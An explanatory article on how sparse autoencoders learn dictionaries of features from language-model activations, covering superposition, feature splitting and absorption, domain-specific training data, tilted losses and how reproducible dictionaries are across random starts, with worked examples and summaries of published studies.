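# Choosing which features a sparse autoencoder learns

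## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what choosing its features means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, and people then try to describe each entry in words. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's first successes to late 2023, on small language models. Within a year, Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4, both large commercial models.

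Training normally determines what each entry in an SAE's dictionary stands for. Someone who wants an entry for a particular concept, such as toxic language, may get one, a dozen narrower ones, or none. Researchers have therefore tried to control what the entries stand for by choosing the training data or the starting point, attaching labels to particular entries, writing the whole dictionary, or altering the larger network. Whether the resulting dictionary still carries information about that network is a harder question, and the answer depends on how an SAE works.

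### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. SAEs often take their input from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers and the token's embedding, which is the vector the network starts from. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

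There is little reason to expect the 17th number in that list to mean anything on its own. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the network would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for meaning in directions. On the usual assumption, a feature (a pattern the network itself represents) has a direction w and a value f, and the activation is a weighted sum:

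x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite word embeddings as early support for this assumption, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen". The assumption may not hold everywhere. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue that some features need more than one dimension. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in some models. That interpretation is disputed, because compressing several correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle.

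A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent many more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and because most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

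The drawback is interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a small example. Three unit-length feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the recovery is exact. But if all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were active.

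Superposition would also explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues mention one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To interpret such a network, we need a list of more directions than it has neurons, and nobody knows those directions in advance.

### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE estimates the list from examples. Researchers run a large body of text through the network, which stays frozen, and collect its activations. Each activation x then passes through an encoder:

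z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The vector z has one number per latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. Each row of W_enc is a pattern to match against x, and the bias b_enc sets how strong the match must be before the latent becomes active. The decoder goes back the other way:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is a fixed offset plus the decoder directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to lower a loss:

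loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction falls from the original. The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent values, and researchers set its weight, λ. Raising λ makes fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder directions to match. These equations use no labels.

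The L1 norm is a proxy for the number of active latents (written L0), which is what researchers care about. But it also pushes all latent values towards zero, even those that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error. They used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

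The choice of k does change the dictionary, though. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with too few or too many active latents mixes correlated features, and argues that most SAEs in use have too few. Good reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee a sensible dictionary either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, but would reveal no structure.

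### Two ways to write the same activation

Take a network with only two dimensions, one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). When both are active with value 1, the activation is x = (1, 1). An SAE whose decoder directions match the features writes this as

(1, 1) = 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)

with two active latents and an L1 cost of 2. An SAE with a latent for the diagonal writes

(1, 1) = √2·(1/√2, 1/√2)

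with one active latent and an L1 cost of √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty is the only difference, and the diagonal is cheaper. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the network's later layers do with x. What counts as one entry is therefore partly a product of the loss.

With one extra latent, the SAE can use the diagonal for (1, 1) and still reconstruct (1, 0) and (0, 1), where only one feature is active. Let the three latents compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and √2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with decoder directions along the first axis, the second axis and the diagonal. Then (1, 0) activates only the first latent, (0, 1) only the second and (1, 1) only the third, and every reconstruction is exact. Suppose both features are active in a fraction q of the activations and exactly one is active in the rest. The average L1 penalty is 1 + q with two latents and about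 1 + 0.41q with three, so the third latent lowers the loss however rare the pair is. It also changes the first latent, which still has the right decoder direction but outputs zero whenever the second feature is present.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made the argument without the arithmetic. Till added that if there is also a rare third feature but only three latents, the SAE may do better by using its last latent for the common pair, leaving the rare feature out of the dictionary. Till suspected that something like this explained latents that Anthropic's researchers had described as "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. The network might instead have one feature for the word and others for the subject.

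In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a toy network with two hidden dimensions and four features. The features formed two sets, comparable to colours and shapes, and every input combined one feature from each set. The network stored each set as two opposite directions along one axis, so the combinations lay on the diagonals. In their initial setting, only one of five SAEs found even a single original feature, and everything else the SAEs learned was a combination.

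The experimenters concede that this set-up favours combinations, since the pair may well be the more natural unit if features never occur alone. So they ran a version in which 75% of the inputs contained a single feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. The experimenters also tested Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on decoder directions that overlap. It didn't help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four axis directions.

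TopK removes the L1 penalty but still favors a single latent for the pair. That latent uses one of the k places instead of two, so the other place can go to a latent that reduces the error elsewhere.

The diagonal could still be the right answer for a real network, which might treat some pairs as units. Reconstruction and sparsity don't distinguish that case from one in which combining the pair only lowers the SAE's loss. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" looks like a mixture, but they admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature to support this.

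### Extracting, selecting and inducing

Extracting features means letting the training loss determine which ones the SAE learns. Researchers train the SAE on unlabelled activations and only afterwards try to work out what its latents represent.

Selecting means using labels after the dictionary has been learned, without changing it. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and recorded the best latent's score. These scores improved as the SAE trained, even though training used no labels. But selecting can only find what is already in the dictionary. If the SAE has spread toxicity over a dozen narrow latents, the best single latent will be a poor toxicity detector, and more labels won't fix that.

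Inducing a feature means making a latent represent a concept chosen in advance. The most direct method includes labels for the concept in the training loss, so that errors on the concept change the SAE's weights. A person can also set a decoder direction by hand. Both methods produce a different dictionary from the one that reconstruction and sparsity alone would have produced.

Choosing the training text falls between extracting features and inducing them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK SAE with k = 64 on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its makers trained it on general text and then on chat conversations, deliberately leaving out data aimed at their classification tasks, and afterwards trained classifiers on the latents. An earlier method they set out to replicate had included data relevant to the classification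 problem. That method didn't use labels to train the latents, but a person's interest in the task still shaped the dictionary through the choice of text.

### Concepts the network has, and concepts it lacks

People who want to induce a latent may be asking for either of two different things. Suppose the frozen network already represents French text along some direction in its activations, but an ordinary SAE has spread it over several latents. A label then picks out that direction and reserves a latent for it, so the person is choosing only how the SAE represents a feature the network already has.

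Now suppose the concept is medical misinformation, and the network represents medical vocabulary but nothing about whether a claim is true. The SAE's only input is x, so if x carries no information about truth, no latent can track it. Training on labels may still produce a latent that looks right, because it follows medical vocabulary, which happens to occur with misinformation in the labelled examples. If the concept is absent, the only way to get it is to train the network itself.

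It can be hard to tell which situation applies. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a concept. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights. Editing the network gives stronger evidence of use, though use can be a matter of degree. In one experiment they review, removing a neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

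A failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept either. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature almost perfectly, because the two are rarely active together, but the best linear probe explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Inducing a feature with labels conflicts with the purpose of an SAE, which is to find what the network already represents. If an SAE trained without labels has a toxicity latent, that is at least some evidence that the network represents toxicity. But if researchers trained the latent on toxicity labels, its presence shows only that the training worked, so evidence about the network has to come from separate tests of whether the latent is faithful to it.

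Still, ordinary SAEs are a weaker standard of comparison than this suggests. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a network's features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full dataset, and doubts that the features SAEs find meet this test. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, and the model's predictions became only as good as those expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

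## What the training loss rewards, and how the choice of data changes it

An SAE is trained without concept labels, but its training loss still favours some concepts over others. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training tends to put them where they lower the average loss most. For a single isolated concept, we can calculate exactly how much a latent lowers the loss.

### When a concept earns its own latent

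Suppose the network represents a concept along a direction u of length 1, with strength a, on a fraction p of tokens, and no existing latent covers any part of it. Without a latent for the concept, the squared error on each of those tokens is a². With a latent whose decoder direction is u and whose value is z, the loss on those tokens becomes

(a − z)² + λz

This is smallest when z = a − λ/2, slightly below the true strength because of the L1 penalty. The loss is then λa − λ²/4. The latent has therefore saved a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)² on each token where the concept is present, and nothing elsewhere. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is

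p(a − λ/2)²

So a latent's worth is proportional to the concept's frequency, and it also depends heavily on the concept's strength. If λ = 0.2, a latent for a concept of strength 1 is worth 0.81p, while one for a concept of strength 0.3 is worth only 0.04p, about twenty times less. Below a strength of 0.1, a latent isn't worth having, however common the concept is.

Learning a concept with a = 1 that appears on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. Splitting the latent for a common concept in two can lower it more. Suppose a concept appears on 1% of tokens and already has a latent along its direction u, but half of its activations are u + 0.1v and half are u − 0.1v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u. The single latent leaves a loss of about 0.200 on these tokens, made up of 0.190 for u, as in the calculation above, and 0.010 for the part along v that it misses.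 Two latents, one pointing at each version, bring the loss down to 0.191. The split therefore lowers the loss by 0.009 on 1% of tokens, or 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ averaged over all tokens.

That is about 110 times the reduction in loss from representing the rare concept. An SAE with one spare latent therefore lowers its loss more by splitting a common concept into two versions 11 degrees apart than by representing the rare one. The rare concept would have to appear about once in 9,000 tokens to reduce the loss as much.

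Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, used this kind of reasoning to model whole dictionaries. They assume that a latent reproduces its feature perfectly, so a latent for a feature of strength 1 is worth p(1 − λ), or 0.80p in the example above. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best dictionary with N latents gives one latent to each of the N most common features. They also assume that features are perpendicular and that each latent represents only one feature, but they acknowledge that real SAEs break both of these assumptions.

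They were mainly concerned with features that take a range of values in several dimensions, such as a circle. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens of them, each covering a shorter arc. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature kept absorbing latents in this way and all the other features were single directions. With 100 million latents, the dictionary learned only 3 million features.

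We don't yet know whether this happens in real networks, because the true frequencies and shapes of features are unknown. Michaud and colleagues also found a reason for optimism, which is that extra latents stopped helping early on when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle.

### What Anthropic found in 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured the effect of frequency using Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest SAE, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live ones.

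Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data, and checked whether the dictionary had a latent for each concept. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. They concluded that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

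They tentatively suggested that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. That would fit the calculation above, because if latents go to the most common concepts first, a dictionary with N latents includes concepts with frequencies down to roughly 1/N.

Even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The formula accounts for this because it applies only to what no other latent represents, so adding a latent for a concept that existing latents mostly cover would gain little.

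The SAEs' training data closely resembled the data that Anthropic had used to train the network, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The SAEs may have lacked latents for rare elements because those elements seldom appeared in the SAEs' training data, or because the network itself had learned less about them. Changing the SAEs' data would help them learn these features only in the first case.

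### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. The u ± 0.1v example is a minimal case. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a real one from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. One SAE had a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail might be useful.

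Absorption is harder to notice. It affects pairs in which one concept, the child, occurs only when another, the parent, is also present. For example, the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. If the parent lies along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1), the only activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the child never occurs alone. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a single latent along the diagonal represents (1, 1) with a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. So the SAE can point the child's latent along the diagonal and set the parent's latent to zero whenever the child is present. The SAE needed a third latent to do this in the earlier example, where either feature could occur alone, but here it needs only the two it already has.

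Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still 5% of the time. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction but was no longer active when the rarer feature was present. The rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

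The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how many of a detector's hits are right with how many true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect). But it was zero on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction overlapped only slightly with the direction of a probe for starting with S (their cosine was 0.12). However, the latent was about five times as active as the general one would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part of the latent's direction perpendicular to the probe's had no significant effect.

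Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Some of these used TopK, so replacing the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

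If someone wants a toxicity latent, absorption is a worse problem than splitting, because the latent could look correct on hundreds of examples and still be zero on a particular slur that has its own latent.

### A chosen concept that is a subtype of another

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another latent is active. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let the child's latent have decoder direction w_c and value z_c, and the parent's w_p and z_p. For any small positive ε,

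w_c z_c + w_p z_p = (w_c + ε w_p) z_c + w_p (z_p − ε z_c)

Both sides give the same reconstruction, but on the right a little of the parent's direction has moved into the child's latent. The parent's value falls by ε z_c. The child's new direction has length about 1 + εc, where c is the cosine of the angle between w_c and w_p, so rescaling it to length 1 raises the child's value by about εc z_c. The penalty therefore falls by about λε(1 − c)z_c, which is positive unless the two directions are identical (c = 1). The change is possible because the parent is active whenever the child is, so its value can drop a little without becoming negative.

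Dorrell's general condition applies to any two latents, d and e, whose decoder directions have cosine c. It requires −c to lie within the range of (e − ē)/ē over all the tokens where d is inactive, where ē is e's overall average. If e is a subtype of d, e is zero whenever d is, so the ratio is always −1 and only c = 1 is allowed. If e is rare and unrelated to d, the range covers every possible cosine, so the pair is stable at any angle. Two correlated concepts can also meet the condition, provided that each sometimes occurs without the other.

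Splitting and absorption both turn an unstable pair of latents into a stable one. If the concepts are dogs and labradors, splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps a dog latent, but it becomes active only for dogs whose breed doesn't have its own latent. In both cases, no latent is active only when another is also active.

Leaving a subtype out of the dictionary can also distort the parent's latent. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that the dictionary misses. It implies that a dog latent will tilt towards labradors if labradors have no latent, even if the network represents the dog and labrador features at right angles. Suppose one dog token in ten is about a labrador and both features have strength 1. Adding 0.1 of the labrador direction to the dog latent's direction then lowers the average squared error on dog tokens from 0.10 to 0.09.

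Many of the concepts that people want to monitor are subtypes. Medical misinformation is a kind of medical text, and asking for someone's birth city is a kind of question. At its optimum, an ordinary SAE won't have both a clean latent for questions and a clean latent for questions about birth cities. If the narrower latent exists, its decoder direction will contain part of the broader one, so steering with it would also push the network towards questions in general. The broader latent will fail to activate on some questions. Mixing the two latents lowers the SAE's loss even when labels are available, so a training term that keeps both clean has to outweigh that reduction.

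A wider dictionary doesn't help, because splitting continues as latents are added. A diagonal latent lowers the loss on any activation that would otherwise use two latents, so with enough latents each distinct direction in the data gets its own. In the notation used here, Dorrell finds that extra latents stop lowering the loss only when no token's reconstruction error is longer than λ/2, the same threshold that a concept's strength must exceed in p(a − λ/2)².

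These results describe an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty, in which training can set each latent's value freely. A real SAE has to compute the values with a one-layer encoder and may not reach the optimum. Still, Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition among the 14 million pairs formed by its 3,700 more active latents.

The same SAE was trained on English web pages, where a latent for French loan words and a latent for "as" and "like" were each sometimes active without the other. On French Wikipedia, the loan-word latent was active so widely that it was always on when the other was. Whether one concept is a subtype of another can therefore depend on the text, and so can which latents are stable.

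### Changing the training text

In p(a − λ/2)², the network determines a, λ is the same for every concept, and whoever chooses the SAE's training text controls p.

Suppose the one-in-a-million concept occurs only in chemistry texts, which make up a thousandth of the corpus. If we train on chemistry alone, the concept appears on one token in a thousand and its latent is worth 8.1 × 10⁻⁴. That is nine times the value of splitting the common concept, if the common concept still appears on 1% of tokens. If we instead raise chemistry's share of the corpus to a tenth, the latent is worth 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, slightly less than splitting the common concept. Training on chemistry alone also means that "this is chemistry" no longer needs a latent, because the decoder's fixed offset can represent whatever is the same on every token.

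Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to do this for biological weapons. The 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to the subject. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. The team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix. Afterwards, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts activated on text about modifying pathogens, and another important one activated on text about the spread of viral particles.

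This reduces the uncertainty in the earlier frequency result. The network stayed the same and only the SAE's data changed, so that data must have been at least part of the reason such latents were missing. But the evidence is thin, since the note gives no measurements beyond these examples. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

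There are three obvious ways to build an SAE for a domain: continue training a general SAE on domain text, train a new SAE on domain text alone, or freeze the general SAE and train a small second one on the errors it makes in the domain. An early experiment on Gemma 2B tried all three with textbook collections of 1 to 10 million tokens. The first two methods preserved the network's predictions slightly better than the third. However, continued training hardly changed the encoder, so the latents still responded to the same text and had the same interpretations.

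The SAE trained on errors learned latents that were less like the existing ones and rarer in ordinary web text. Two people who didn't know which SAE each latent came from rated 200 latents from mathematics textbooks, and judged the error-trained latents more specific to mathematics than those from the new SAE. The experiment covered only one network and a few subjects, but it suggests that reconstructing a domain well and finding new latents for it are different goals.

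In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents that the paper lists for comparison include ones for "often" and for "a" and "an".

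As expected, a general SAE does worse on medical text, since it has to cover far more than medicine. The lists are also selected examples, and high scores on them don't always mean that a latent responds to a medical concept. One latent with an F1 score of 0.97 was active on both mitral valve prolapse and uterine prolapse. O'Neill and colleagues call it the "lapse" feature, and it may well respond to the spelling.

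*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) developed the third route. A frozen general SAE reconstructs x as x̂. A second SAE also reads x, but it is trained on domain text to predict the error x − x̂. Adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, compared with about 50 active in the general SAE.

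On Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model from Alibaba, the largest gain was on Russian text, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.46 to 0.73. On chemistry it rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Koriagin and colleagues also compared several methods on debates at the United Nations:

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | Active latents per token, UN debates |
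|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 0.72 | 0.69 | 56 |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 0.72 | 0.77 | 61 |
| New latents added to the general SAE, random start | 0.72 | 0.77 | 64 |
| Most-changed latents copied from a retrained SAE | 0.72 | 0.70 | 57 |
| Whole SAE retrained on the debates | 0.52 | 0.85 | 50 |

Retraining the whole SAE gave the best result on the debates but ruined the dictionary for everything else. Adding new latents while keeping the old ones fixed did almost exactly as well as the second SAE, with slightly more active latents. So most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old dictionary fixed, and less from using the error as the target.

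The worked example suggests that a frozen dictionary helps because it leaves less to gain from splitting common concepts, so more of the new latents can go to concepts that the general SAE missed. The general SAE leaves an error of 0.1u ± 0.1v on the common concept's tokens. Correcting this error with two new latents reduces the loss by only 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ for splitting the original latent.

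### Finding rare text and tilting the loss

Domain text can be hard to find. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small seed sample to search a much larger corpus for related text. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a collection of web pages, and continued training a general SAE for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. They call the resulting model a specialised SAE.

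They tried three ways to choose the text. The first, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. The second, dense retrieval, turns the seed and each document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words. The third reorders the results of one of these searches, ranking documents higher when the SAE's training gradient on them points the same way as it does on the seed. Training on those documents should also lower the loss on the seed.

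Reordering gave the best results, but they were only slightly better than those of dense retrieval alone. Reordering, dense retrieval and BM25 all beat continued training on the whole web collection. BM25 and repeated training on the seed both did noticeably worse on physics text in a different format. The repeated training seemed to teach the SAE the layout of the papers.

To see whether the specialised SAE covered rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues looked at which output tokens each latent's decoder direction promotes. The specialised SAE had latents for a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than did an SAE trained further on ordinary web text, and many of these tokens were physics terms. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that promotes a rare word isn't necessarily a latent for the concept.

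Even within physics, the ordinary loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also changed how the loss combines the examples in a batch. Instead of the mean, they use a tilted loss,

(1/t) log mean exp(t · loss)

where t is a number that the researchers set. When t is close to zero this is the ordinary mean, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each example's influence on training is proportional to exp(t · loss). Suppose a batch has 99 tokens whose concept already has a latent, with a loss of 0.19 each, and one token whose concept has none, with a loss of 1. Under the ordinary mean, the last token has 1% of the influence. With t = 10 it has about 97%.

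With the tilt, a concept's worth therefore depends less on its frequency than p(a − λ/2)² describes, although the concept still has to appear in the batch. In a test on a very small language model, the tilted SAE had lower maximum errors on rare tokens and a slightly higher average error. In the physics experiment, stronger tilts produced latents for more of the rare tokens.

But the latents also became active on a wider range of text. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which tilting catches more cases of rare concepts but gives less precise control over any one of them. Descriptions of the tilted SAE's latents were better at predicting when they would be active, perhaps because broad latents are easier to describe. Because the tilt depends only on the size of the loss, it gives garbled text that is hard to reconstruct the same weight as a rare concept.

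Their most practical test used specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary mean. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on a balanced set. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with specialised ones, which used five biographies as the seed. Almost all of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after the removal, which gave 89.0% with general SAEs and 89.5% with specialised ones. They also chose which latents to remove using labels from the balanced set, which someone with only the biased data wouldn't have.

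### A domain but not a named concept

These methods all make the dictionary more detailed in a chosen domain, but they don't determine which concepts within it get latents. Training on more text about pathogens increases how often the SAE sees pathogens mentioned, but also laboratories, patients and the phrases that biologists use, and it still ranks all of these by the same rule. A common word in medical text can be split across many latents before a rare disease gets one.

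Collecting text about exactly one concept may not produce a single latent for it, because the reward for splitting also grows with p. If the concept in the worked example appeared on half of all tokens, the reward for splitting it into u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v would be 4.5 × 10⁻³, fifty times more than before, and each part could then split again. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this. Extra text about biological weapons led to latents for particular aspects of the subject, and the note reports no single latent for the subject as a whole. If every token contained the concept at the same strength, the decoder's offset would represent it and it would need no latent.

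The choice of training text also can't determine which latent learns a given concept. Shuffling an SAE's latents, while keeping each one's encoder weights and decoder direction together, leaves the loss unchanged, so no training text can make latent 17 the one for mononucleosis. Someone who trains on medical text still has to search the finished dictionary for the latent they want, and may have to search again after every run, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries.

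## How far the data leave the dictionary open

SAEs that learn different dictionaries from the same activations can reach almost the same loss. If many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, then choosing one that contains a particular concept should raise the loss only slightly. But then a low loss can't show that the choice was right.

### Comparing dictionaries from different starts

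In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

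A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so partners could still differ a good deal, but it is far above chance. Activations in Pythia 160M, one of the small language models they used, have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. The overlap decreased with wider SAEs and increased with longer training. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

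Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair as an illustration, but it means that a dictionary can lack a concept because of its random start. Someone who doesn't find the latent they want may find it by training again with a different one.

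ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even when both had similar numbers of active latents. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

### What the dictionaries have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. They classed 52% of latents as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

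This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries here were smaller, the activations came from a different part of a different network, and only the decoder directions had to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that the L1 penalty makes dictionaries more reproducible, but they also found that it reduces how much of the variance in the activations the dictionaries explain. With about 62 active latents, a ReLU SAE had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold, fell between the two, explaining 88% of the variance with 62% stable latents and 3% unstable ones.

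Most of the SAE's contribution comes from its stable latents. The researchers removed random sets of latents, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the unstable ones, which had little effect. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

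However, the unstable latents had some structure. Their decoder directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions were similar across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. The region is large, taking up about 60% of the residual stream by their measure of effective dimension.

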